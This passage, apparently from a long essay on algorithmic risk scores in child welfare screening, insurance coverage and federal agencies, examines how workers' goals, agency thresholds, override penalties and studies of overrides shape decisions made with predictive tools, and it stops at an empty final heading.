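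Some duties to the person in the case do not depend on a forecast. Sivaraman and colleagues cite studies of homelessness services and unemployment support, which found that tools tend to treat caseworkers as people who accept some clients and turn others away. Caseworkers also see advocating for clients and matching them with services as part of their job. One widely used questionnaire in homelessness services ranked clients by vulnerability. *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (Masrani, Messier and colleagues, 2025) recounts earlier research in which staff felt unable to use such tools with integrity, in a way that honoured clients' needs.

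A ranking helps an agency decide who should get scarce housing first. But a caseworker who has agreed to help a client owes that client something regardless of their place in the ranking. Successful advocacy for one client can push back someone who has greater need but a less persistent caseworker, so an agency has a reason to limit advocacy even when it comes from a real duty.

Workers in the same building may not share an objective either. Masrani and colleagues spent 18 months at a large emergency shelter in Calgary, where a staff committee reviews decisions to bar clients for dangerous behaviour. Barring a client protects other people in the shelter, but it can leave that client without warmth in a Canadian winter. Some staff thought the shelter should never bar anyone, and others wanted it to follow its barring policies strictly, so somebody would have to choose between these views before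 a tool could serve "the staff's objective".

### Goals that deserve less deference

Some of workers' goals are not meant to benefit the person in the case. Workers in Allegheny County had to write out their reasons when they overrode the highest scores, and they found this tedious. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that workers may sometimes have accepted scores they disagreed with to avoid this work. One screener reported following the tool more often when in a hurry. When workers make a decision to save time, that goal should have little influence on what the tool predicts.

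Workload can still be a legitimate concern, because a visit to one family may delay a visit to another in greater danger. One supervisor closed a case with a score of 13 partly to avoid burdening caseworkers. One screener guessed that following the tool every time would require at least 50% more caseworkers. But the family in the closed case had no say in this trade-off, and managers are the ones who can hire more staff.

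Avoiding blame is harder to defend as an objective, although the pressure behind it is real. Some workers went along with high scores against their own judgement because they feared managers would accuse them of not using the tool. Saxena and Guha describe how child welfare agencies face public criticism both when removal harms a child and when they fail to remove a child who is later abused. Under that pressure, a worker may choose whichever decision is easier to explain afterwards.

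A few workers did not want to know how their decisions turned out. In the design interviews, one supervisor said of cases that had left the call centre, "I don't care what happens with it." The supervisor was already overloaded and feared that managers would use outcome figures to judge staff. These are understandable reasons for not wanting the figures, but poor reasons to leave what happens to the child out of the tool's objective.

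Prejudice has the weakest claim of all, but it can be hard to tell from experience. Flügge and Møller studied Danish job placement during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that caseworkers' use of physical cues could turn into bias. An experienced caseworker may learn something from a client's appearance that no document records, or may only be applying a stereotype, and may not know which.

Some Allegheny screeners recognised this risk in themselves and valued the score as a check on it. One would give the score more weight when a report concerned a dirty house, because it was hard to tell whether the concern was for the child or was "just a value or moral judgment". The same screener would also do so where personal bias might lead to underplaying a risk. Another thought that decisions had become a little more consistent since the county introduced the tool. The score helps such workers pursue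 their own aims, but only where the model has not learned the same bias from past removals.

Workers can also pursue their aims by changing what they enter into the tool. One said they did not want "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering the allegation type if they thought it would raise the score unfairly. This may have protected a family from an inflated score or hidden a danger, and a supervisor who saw only the final score could not tell which. When the researchers suggested letting workers remove inputs openly, two screeners worried about their own bias and proposed showing supervisors both the original and the adjusted score.

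### The pattern in other workplaces

Recent studies suggest that the tension also exists outside public services, but that its form depends on who makes the final decision. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who worked with AI in healthcare, finance and management. The six doctors could still act on their own view of what a patient needed. "We make the final call," one radiologist said. In finance, an automated system approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain its decisions to customers. A banker who thought a customer deserved the loan could say so in that conversation, but no longer made the decision.

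*Frontstage Mediation Work* (2026) describes a similar situation in passenger transport. Staff had to deal with passengers when an automated decision was correct for the operation but not what the passengers expected. They kept the service running by smoothing over these conflicts, and their employer did not formally recognise the work.

Workers' aims can also change with their working conditions. When Denmark closed its job centres in the spring of 2020, caseworkers had to assess clients remotely. Flügge and Møller, in *From Efficiency to Care*, interviewed six job consultants every week for ten weeks and found that the logic of their work shifted from efficiency towards care. The consultants might therefore have given the employment agency different answers about what its model should predict, depending on when it asked.

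Some evidence counts against a general conflict between workers and their employers. In *AI in the Workplace* (2026), five IT workers and five restaurant workers said that their goals matched their employer's. The healthcare workers all described their institution's goal as optimising patient care, although one was more interested in research. One IT worker complained that "AI is forcing us to move in one particular direction". But these answers concern an employer's goals in general, and people can share a general goal while disagreeing about a prediction target. Allegheny County's screeners and department leaders all want to protect children, but they disagree about whether a possible removal two years from now is a reason to send an investigator today.

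## How agency leadership steers decisions through thresholds, defaults and monitoring

Allegheny County's leaders could set rules for what staff must do when a high score appears, without persuading screeners that a possible removal in two years is a reason to investigate now. They could also change those rules without changing the model. Two counties could run the same model on the same families and investigate different ones if their leaders chose different rules.

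### The cut-off and the default

At the time of the study by Kawakami and colleagues, a score of 18 or higher meant a "mandatory" screen-in, but a supervisor could still close the case after completing an override process.

Scores of 18 to 20 covered the 15% of children with the highest predicted risk. Lowering the cut-off to 16 would have covered another 10% without changing the model's estimate for any child. Choosing a cut-off means deciding how many needless investigations to accept for each additional child found in danger. But because the score is a rank, leaders can choose "the top 15%" without stating how many they would accept or knowing how likely removal is for a child who scores 18.

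A default makes one decision easier than the other. A supervisor can accept a mandatory screen-in by doing nothing, but has to act and explain to override it. The county also screens out low-scoring reports by default, but only where every child is at least seven. The age limit is a value judgement that leaders added to the score. They were not willing to let a low score close a report about a toddler by default.

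Workers found middling scores, between about 10 and 14, hard to interpret and generally disregarded them. The lack of a clear instruction may not be the only reason, since these scores are less informative than a 2 or a 20. The cut-off also seems to have influenced decisions on scores below 18, as with the screener who felt obliged to screen in a case that the mandatory rule did not cover.

### Paperwork and monthly reviews

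The tool's designers intended the written reasons for overriding a mandatory screen-in to make staff slow down and reflect, and to give them a way to report scores that looked wrong.

Workers doubted that the channel worked. One supervisor usually got no sign that anyone had read the explanations and considered them a waste of time. Others got replies but found them unhelpful, dismissive or hostile. One worker said, "We are told why we're wrong," describing replies that explained why the score had been right. Some stopped sending feedback. The county then lost reports that might have helped it find the model's mistakes, while staff still had to write the explanations.

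An internal analytics team also held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode the mandatory screen-ins. The workers did not know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but they believed they had exceeded an unstated limit in some months. This was part of the pressure that led some of them to agree with scores against their own judgement. An unstated limit may put more pressure on staff than a stated one, because supervisors who have to guess how many overrides managers will tolerate have a reason to stay well below that number.

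This is the workers' account of the pressure, and the managers may have meant the meetings only to check how the rule was working. But the account helps explain a change the workers described. They believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they were used to it and partly because they had stopped expecting their objections to matter. A manager who saw only a falling override rate could easily conclude that staff had come to trust the score.

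Supervisors also faced pressure from caseworkers. One supervisor said that caseworkers sometimes complained about having to investigate cases the supervisor had screened in only because of organisational pressure. Caseworkers never see the score, so the supervisor could not easily explain those decisions to them. Each rule has a reason, but together the rules left supervisors answering for decisions without being able to give the main reason for them.

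### Withholding the model's details

The county publishes technical documents about the AFST, but it deliberately gave its hotline staff little information about how the model works. Designers and administrators worried that workers who knew the details would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. The worry is reasonable, since one worker already held back when entering allegations for fear of raising the score unfairly.

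Secrecy also makes the default harder to challenge. A supervisor who thinks a family's score of 19 is too high cannot show that it is high for a bad reason without knowing why the family received it. One screener said that using the tool without knowing what data went into it was like "religious faith".

The workers tried to learn for themselves what affected the score. They bet informally on what a family's score would be, and they ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person's records mattered. Many of their conclusions were right. For example, they believed that repeated referrals raised the score, and the model does give past referrals a positive weight.

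Other conclusions were wrong. Workers thought that adding people to a report raised the score, which is true of parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but the number of children has a negative weight. One supervisor thought that receiving public assistance helped raise the score, although the developers had stopped using welfare records in November 2018. A supervisor who discounts a high score for that reason is correcting for data the model no longer uses. Kawakami and colleagues doubted whether secrecy had achieved its purpose, and found that it left workers distrustful and poorly equipped to use the tool.

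### What a penalty for disagreeing does to a decision

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses this kind of pressure with a principal-agent model, which economists use to study people who make decisions on someone else's behalf. The principal designs a tool that recommends one of two actions, and the agent sees the recommendation and decides. Each may have information the other lacks, just as the AFST draws on years of records while the screener has spoken to the caller.

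In the hotline's terms, let *c_I* be the cost of a needless investigation and *c_II* the cost of a missed danger. Let *p* be the probability that the child is in danger, given everything the worker knows, including the recommendation. By the same rule as the bail judge's, the worker should investigate when

*p* > *p\** = *c_I* / (*c_I* + *c_II*)

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal cost, Δ, which the worker bears after closing a case that the tool recommended screening in, if the child turns out to have been in danger. This raises the expected cost of closing the case from *p* × *c_II* to *p* × (*c_II* + Δ), so for cases with that recommendation the threshold falls to

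*c_I* / (*c_I* + *c_II* + Δ)

Suppose the worker and the agency both think a missed danger is three times as bad as a needless investigation, so *c_I* = 1 and *c_II* = 3. Both would want an investigation when the probability of danger is above 0.25. If Δ = 2, the worker's threshold falls to 1/6, or about 0.17. A worker who puts the probability at 0.20 will then investigate, even though neither the worker nor the agency would want this based only on the harm from the two errors.

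If the worker closes 100 such cases, 20 children are left in danger, a loss of 20 × 3 = 60. If the worker investigates them all, 80 families go through a needless investigation, a loss of 80. The penalty has therefore made the outcome worse by the agency's own standard.

A recommendation can also change decisions for a good reason. If a score of 19 makes the screener think danger is more likely, *p* rises and may cross the original threshold. A penalty can instead lower the threshold below *p*, even if *p* hasn't changed. In both cases, an outside observer sees a screener look at the score and change a recommendation.

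McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty makes the worker follow the recommendation at least as often and never lowers the principal's expected losses. Any added losses come from workers not using what they know. The penalty has no effect on workers who are certain of the right answer, and it has more effect when the decision is hard. In some settings, the agency would do better to give no recommendation than to give one that staff are afraid to contradict, so McLaughlin and Spiess consider withholding some recommendations.

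The penalty may come from a fear of audits or public blame rather than from a manager. It may also come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Workers may treat the tool's recommendation as the normal course and feel worse about an error after departing from it. In the example, Δ would equal 2 if they felt such losses about 1.7 times as strongly as equal gains.

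The pressure is also likely to be lopsided. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a judge who needlessly jails a defendant may face no scrutiny, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. At a hotline, a child's death after an overridden score of 19 could end a supervisor's career, while an investigation that found nothing would probably attract little notice.

Paperwork affects the decision differently, because the worker has to do it whether or not the override turns out to be right. McLaughlin and Spiess treat this as a flat cost, *d*, for any departure from the recommendation. The threshold for a case that the tool recommends screening in becomes

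(*c_I* − *d*) / (*c_I* + *c_II*)

With the same costs as before, *d* = 0.5 halves the threshold to 0.125. If *d* = 1, the threshold is zero, so the worker will investigate whenever there is any chance of danger. If *d* is above 1, the worker will investigate even when certain that the child is safe, because closing the case is worse for the worker than a needless investigation. A monthly count of overrides works more like *d* than like Δ, because it includes correct overrides.

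### When the worker and the agency weigh errors differently

The discussion so far has assumed that the worker and the agency agree on how bad each error is. McLaughlin and Spiess note that when the worker and the agency disagree, the same pressure may improve decisions from the agency's point of view.

Suppose a worker thinks a needless investigation is twice as bad as the agency does, so *c_I* = 2 and *c_II* = 3. The worker's threshold is 2/5, or 0.40, while the agency's is still 0.25. A penalty of Δ = 3 lowers the worker's threshold to 2/8, or 0.25. In cases that the tool recommends screening in, the worker now decides as the agency would with the same information.

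Consider 100 cases in which the worker puts the probability of danger at 0.30. Without the penalty, the worker closes them all and 30 children remain in danger, a loss of 90 by either side's figures. With the penalty, the worker investigates them all, 70 of them needlessly. Those needless investigations are a loss of 70 by the agency's figures, which is an improvement, but 140 by the worker's, which is much worse than closing the cases.

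The penalty therefore lets the agency control workers who do not share its aims, but is wasteful when they already do. The arithmetic cannot show whose costs are right. In a later model, presented in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) allow for a decision-maker who does not share the designer's objective, but they still judge the result by the designer's. Whether agency leaders are entitled to impose their weights on staff is a separate question.

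Even leaders who are entitled to set a penalty would find it hard to choose the right one. They would need to know how each worker weighs the two errors, but they mostly see decisions. If they applied Δ = 3 to everyone, they would correct the worker in the second example but push the worker in the first from 0.25 down to about 0.14, further from the agency's aim. An office probably employs both kinds of worker, so a single override policy can have both effects.

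The formula also assumes that the worker and the agency are estimating the same thing. At the Allegheny hotline, many screeners were judging immediate danger, while leaders also wanted them to consider risk over two years. A penalty can make screeners investigate more of the families the tool flags, but they will still close the flagged cases that show the least immediate danger, even if other flagged families have a lower long-term risk. Leaders could therefore get the number of investigations they wanted, but not of the families they had in mind.

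### A length-of-stay forecast as a staff target

Managers can also use a forecast as a target for their staff. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) summarises a proposed class action alleging that UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny care in breach of patients' insurance agreements. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people.

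UnitedHealth Group gives its own account in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company says nH Predict uses the experience of similar patients to estimate, among other things, how long someone will stay in a skilled nursing facility. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, work with the patients and facilities. A coordinator may approve more days of care but may not deny them, and refers doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. The directors decide by Medicare's criteria and, the company states, do not rely on nH Predict.

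The coordinators use the forecast to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs the facility. According to the company, the forecast influences the timing of the review but not the decision on whether coverage should continue. The timing still matters to the patient, because an earlier review gives a physician an earlier opportunity to end the coverage.

Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes a stronger means of control. Citing an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, Potter writes that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to the average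 across many patients, coordinators would have had more room in each case, but they would still have had to offset one patient's long stay with shorter stays for others.

Such a target would weaken the defence that only physicians deny coverage. Medical directors review the cases that coordinators refer to them, and a coordinator who is about to miss a target has a reason to refer a patient instead of approving more days. The physician could then apply Medicare's criteria honestly, but to patients whom the forecast had helped to select. A physician's review can also be a formality. Potter reports that plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit allege that a system at the insurer Cigna let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

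UnitedHealth Group defends its reviews partly on grounds of cost. It argues that Congress created Medicare Advantage to reduce Medicare spending, and that the government expects private plans to cut care patients do not need. It describes naviHealth's aim as appropriate care in the most appropriate setting. Controlling costs is a legitimate aim here, since Medicare pays for a stay in a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled care every day and can in practice get it only there. But that test depends on the individual patient's needs, so a patient may still pass it on day 25 even if most similar patients went home on day 20.

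The lead plaintiff's case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to Potter, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. According to the complaint, patients who appealed got about 90% of these denials reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is not an error rate for all denials.

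The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict determined who lost coverage. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. The remaining contract claims depend largely on whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth Group objected to handing over records of employees' pay and discipline, calling the records irrelevant.

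In March 2026 the court largely sided with the plaintiffs. It ordered UnitedHealth to produce performance evaluations and pay records for coordinators and medical directors, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The staff records could show whether managers rewarded coordinators for matching the forecast, which can't be learned from a description of who may approve or deny care.

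In May 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set December 2027 as the earliest trial date (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). These dates may slip, because on 1 September the court gave the plaintiffs another month to name their experts and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines.

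### Scores and queues in US federal agencies

The US government publishes a yearly inventory in which federal agencies describe their uses of AI. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the inventories for 2023 to 2025, and the 2025 inventory had 3,611 entries. One entry is for the Hurricane Score, which immigration officers at the Department of Homeland Security use when supervising people outside detention.

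The department defends the score in its entry, saying that it "supports more consistent and efficient case reviews" while keeping assessments individual. It also concedes that an inaccurate score might lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for a person. Consistency matters to people whose freedom might otherwise depend on which officer handles their case. But if officers consistently follow a score that is wrong about a certain kind of person, they will treat all such people wrongly.

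Whether the assessments stay individual depends on the same kinds of rules as in Allegheny County, such as whether officers must explain departures from the score and whether managers count those departures. The public can learn little about these rules from the inventory. Das and colleagues found that entries often named who could review or correct an output but rarely explained how officers weighed it against other evidence. Fewer than one in five entries for high-impact uses listed established training for operators. The 2025 release also dropped a question from the previous year about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement.

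Agency leaders can also influence decisions by choosing which cases get a quick answer and which get a second look. The Social Security Administration uses one model to find disability claims that staff will very likely approve and for which medical evidence is readily available, so that they can decide them quickly. This saves staff time and spares some disabled people a long wait. But a claimant with an unusual condition or scattered medical records may wait longer than one who is no more disabled, even if the same official would eventually approve both claims.

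The administration uses two other models to pick out claims with a high likelihood of error for closer review. This monitoring is more targeted than counting overrides, because reviewers look at the claim itself and can find that the original decision was right. It could still pressure staff. If they learn which decisions the models tend to flag, they can avoid a review by deciding those claims the way the models predict.

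## What an override shows: error, extra knowledge or a different goal

A team of child welfare caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, closed a report of suspected neglect although the county's tool gave the child a risk score of 19 out of 20. Explaining why the score seemed too high, one caseworker said, "I'm not hearing that [the child] is malnourished," and added that the boy had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually got home from school that day. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) describes the case.

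This override has three possible explanations. The caseworkers may have misjudged the risk to the boy. They may have had information that the model lacked, since the score used nothing from the new report. Or they may have had a different goal, and thought a possible removal within two years was no reason to investigate a family whose child seemed safe enough now.

An agency's records usually contain the score and the decision but little of the reasoning. In an invented example, a model gives a child a 35% chance of removal, and the agency wants to investigate whenever the chance is above 25%. Three workers each close the report for a different reason. The first wrongly puts the chance at 10%. The second correctly puts it at 10%, because the relative responsible for most of the family's records has moved away. The third agrees that the chance is 35% but thinks an investigation is justified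 only above 40%. The database shows the same score and decision for all three. If managers make all of them follow the score, the worker who misjudged the risk will do better and the one who knew about the relative will do worse. Whether the worker with the 40% threshold does better depends on whose threshold is right.

Following up the children would only partly solve the problem, since closing a report can itself prevent a removal. A single outcome also proves little, because most children with even the highest score would stay at home. In Douglas County, a score of 20 meant about a 35% chance of removal within two years. Over many cases, an analyst might learn whether the children a worker left alone did better than the model predicted, which would help to distinguish the worker with extra knowledge from the one who misjudged the risk. But the worker with the higher threshold would still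 look like the one who misjudged the risk, because both leave alone children with a 35% chance of removal.

Researchers often call it *algorithm aversion* when people ignore a useful tool and *automation bias* when they follow a tool despite evidence that it is wrong. Both diagnoses depend on knowing what the right decision was. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that trusting a tool differs from following it when the tool's target leaves out some of what matters to the decision.

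### What caseworkers said about the scores

Like the AFST, Douglas County's tool gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. It uses 460 variables about families' child welfare history and public benefits. Teams of caseworkers read the family's history and the new report, discuss them and reach a view before they open the score. A recording of the meeting can therefore capture what they thought before and after seeing it.

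The county randomly assigned some teams to see the scores and let researchers film the meetings. Of 52 recordings, 41 were usable, and they covered 207 referrals, some of which went to teams without the tool. The caseworkers spent about 12 minutes on each referral. Eiermann and colleagues sorted the caseworkers' remarks into themes and also tested whether referrals with higher scores were investigated more often.

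The teams welcomed very high or low scores that agreed with them and mostly ignored those in the middle. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen showed the removal rate predicted for each score, but nobody discussed it. Discussing it might have shown a team whether it disagreed with the model about the risk or with the agency about how much risk justified an investigation.

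When a high or low score contradicted a team's decision, the caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the score. Some of their reasons pointed to extra knowledge. They defended four decisions to close reports by noting that social workers were already in contact with the family, or that someone had referred the parents to a substance abuse counsellor. Other reasons were mistaken. Caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool did not use those records.

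Some reasons were ambiguous. A team closed another report with a score of 19 because the concerns about the parents' substance use were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. The caseworkers may have meant that old concerns should not count as grounds for a new investigation, which is a view about the purpose of screening. Or they may have meant that old concerns are weak predictors of future danger, which is a factual claim that the model's training data could contradict.

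These explanations are also imperfect evidence of why the teams decided as they did. The caseworkers had usually made up their minds before they saw the score, and the researchers never heard them criticise a score that agreed with their decision. Some of the reasons may have been justifications they would not have needed if the score had been lower.

The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team was about to close a report of physical abuse when it saw a score of 16. A caseworker then argued that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the caseworkers alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed combining the report with it. Neither score gave the team a new fact about the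 allegation. The caseworkers may have raised their estimate of the danger, or become less willing to risk missing it.

Across the referrals, the researchers found no significant association between score and decision. Their logistic regression estimated that the log-odds of an investigation changed by −0.02 for each extra point of score (standard error 0.04). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06, which includes zero, or no association. At the upper end, the odds of an investigation would be about three times as high for a score of 20 as for a score of 1, so the sample is too small to rule out a substantial association.

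A regression of this kind also doesn't isolate the influence of the scores. Teams that never saw a score could still investigate high-scoring families more often, because they read many of the same records that the model uses. The transcripts are better evidence, and they suggest that scores rarely changed caseworkers' minds, though they cover only one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching. In the county's larger randomised trial, investigations of high-risk cases rose slightly when workers saw the scores.

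### When the AFST showed wrong scores

A fault in Allegheny County's AFST gave researchers a different way to study overrides. Until February 2019, the tool's database queries sometimes returned a zero when a family's records contained a higher number. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records. Researchers could not ethically have deliberately given screeners false scores about real children.

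De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score shown on the screen with the score the model should have produced. They used referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, both before and after the tool's introduction. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals.

Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. If they had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score at the same rate. The investigations gave some support to the screeners' decisions, because caseworkers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

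Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the families the tool had wrongly flagged for a mandatory screen-in, compared with 66% of all flagged families. The difference suggests that they resisted some of the wrong flags.

This is good evidence that screeners used more than the score, but it does not show that they recognised which scores were wrong. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that the errors were partly predictable from the features of a case, so they were not random. Among families with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was right. If screeners had only corrected the error, they would have treated the two groups alike. The families with understated scores were probably in more danger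 for reasons that the correct score also missed, and the screeners may have learned those reasons from the call.

The follow-up also contains some evidence of automation bias. Screeners investigated wrongly flagged families at a higher rate than similar families without a flag, but those investigations less often led to services or to reopening an earlier case. This is consistent with the mandatory default causing needless investigations, but the 41 cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

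In both studies, researchers could check the results of investigations but not of closing a report, so they know least about the overrides most likely to leave a child in danger. Their measure of success also suits screeners who want to get help to families. If they had counted only removals as successes, some of the same decisions would have looked like errors.

The racial figures have the same ambiguity. After the tool's introduction, screeners investigated 62% of referrals involving Black children and 53% of the others. If the county had investigated the same number of families but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. Screeners therefore produced a smaller gap than the tool alone would have. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that screeners followed scores more closely for one group than for another, and attributed the smaller gap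 to the other things screeners considered. These could include better information about the families, a wish to treat them fairly, or both.

Extra information justifies an override only if the score does not already reflect it. A screener who raises the estimated risk because of a parent's jail record may be counting that record twice. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, note that Allegheny screeners were unsure which information the model used. They tested whether reminders about what a model lacks could help with a similar problem. In their experiment, 664 participants predicted house prices using a model that lacked some features of each house. Reminders during the task led participants to combine the model's prediction with their own judgement more often, but did not make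 them more accurate. Less experienced participants did worse when they learned about the missing features only during training. Screeners would probably find it harder than these participants did to judge how much weight their extra information deserves, because a predicted house price can later be checked against the correct one.

### Senior and newer screeners

If overrides came from skill, one might expect experienced workers to make better ones. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) studied 28,736 Allegheny referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They classed 11 screeners as senior, who had each handled at least 300 referrals before the AFST arrived and at least 300 afterwards. They classed 16 as junior, who had started after it arrived and had each handled at least 300. The remaining 49 were mostly temporary staff. The average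 displayed score was about 13 in each group.

Senior screeners investigated more families at almost every score. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the type of allegation, the people involved, the month and the supervisor. At a score of 13, junior screeners were about six percentage points less likely to recommend an investigation. Their decisions also followed the score slightly more closely. Each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 for senior ones.

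A worker who sees a missed danger as especially bad will investigate more families at every level of risk, so the gap could reflect a difference in goals. Senior screeners may instead have learned to notice dangers that don't appear in the records. Or they may have had harder cases, since supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff.

The faulty scores partly test the skill explanation. Where the tool had not flagged a family for mandatory screen-in, an understated score was associated with a 14 to 15 percentage point increase in investigations in all three groups. If senior screeners had been much better at reading the records, they should have caught more of these errors. They may still have been better at judging what a caller said, which this comparison would not reveal. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of actual maltreatment and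 did not try to judge which group made better decisions.

Agreement among screeners is another clue, because one screener's odd decision could be a slip, but many screeners are unlikely to make the same slip on the same kind of case. Only one screener handles each call, so researchers have to estimate how much others would agree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, trained a model to predict hotline screeners' decisions and calculated how much each screener's past cases influenced each prediction. If a confident prediction depended on many screeners rather than one or two, they inferred that the screeners would agree.

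Researchers found cases that hotline workers treated as high risk but that models trained to predict removal did not. A history of substance abuse, for example, might justify a home visit even if a removal is unlikely. Workers may agree on such cases because they share a goal or knowledge. They may also share a prejudice, as the researchers warn, and no one can rule that out from the decisions alone.

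### When a score changes the goal

A worker's goal may also change after the tool arrives. Advocates of risk scores often assume that a score improves a decision-maker's estimate of risk without changing how much weight they give to risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested this assumption with 2,140 people recruited online in the United States. Some considered whether to jail defendants before trial, and others whether to approve government loans for home improvements. In each setting, only some participants saw a risk score.

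If people who saw a score rejected more loans than people who did not, they might have thought the applicants riskier, or they might have become less willing to accept the same risk. To distinguish these explanations, Green and Chen needed both risk estimates and decisions. Asking everyone for both would have drawn their attention to risk and spoiled the comparison, so Green and Chen asked about a quarter of the participants only to estimate risk and the rest only to make decisions. For each defendant or applicant, they used the average estimate to represent the risk that decision-makers perceived, with separate averages for people who saw the score and people who did not. If a score changed only the estimates, people who perceived the same risk should have made the same decisions with or without it.

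The loan results were clearly different. The score lowered the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3% and made participants' estimates more accurate, but participants also became more cautious. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it. In a simulation where only the estimates changed, the rejection rate fell from 22.2% to 14.9%. When the simulation also included the increased caution, the rate was 23.2%, slightly higher than without the score.

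In the bail setting, participants who saw the score became more sensitive to differences in risk. They were 6.3 percentage points less likely to jail a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and 8.7 points more likely to jail one with a perceived risk of 60%. In the simulation, this change widened the gap between Black and white defendants' detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. The participants did not seem to notice that they were giving risk more weight. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on it.

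McLaughlin and Spiess showed how a penalty for disagreeing with a tool can move a worker's threshold. Green and Chen's participants faced no such penalty, but their decisions shifted anyway. Part of the bail result might have another cause. Without a score, people's estimates for the same defendant may have varied more, and using their average would make decisions look less sensitive to risk than they were. This cannot easily explain the loan result, because more varied estimates would have produced more rejections of low-risk applicants without the score, and Green and Chen found more rejections with it.

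The participants made decisions about profiles in an online task and were not judges or loan officers. A similar change may have happened in Allegheny County. After the county adopted the AFST, screeners investigated more of the families with the highest correct scores, even when the fault hid the mandatory flag. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool may have made screeners pay more attention to family history in general. But most of these families still had fairly high displayed scores, so the screeners may have been responding to those.

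If a score does change people's goals, a fall in overrides could also mean that workers have adopted the tool's goal in place of their own.

### Leniency towards young defendants

Experienced judges sometimes keep their own goals when they are given a risk score. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges received scores that predicted reoffending. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But the judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend.

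Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who shares this view may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still choose a shorter sentence. A researcher who judged the sentence only by reoffending would record a prediction error. A judge who underestimated the risk would also be lenient, so the leniency does not prove that the judges estimated it correctly. But the legal tradition adds evidence, beyond the pattern of decisions, that the judges have a different goal.

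In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York City judges' bail decisions with a model's predictions. They found that judges released many defendants whom the model ranked as very risky, and concluded that using the model could reduce crime without jailing more people. They also recognised that the model's decisions could look better than they were if judges had goals that the model left out, a problem they called *omitted payoff bias*. To check for it, they tested whether the gains held for other outcomes, such as violent crime, and whether the model could achieve them without widening racial gaps. This kind of check works only for concerns that researchers think of and can measure.

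### A test for prediction mistakes

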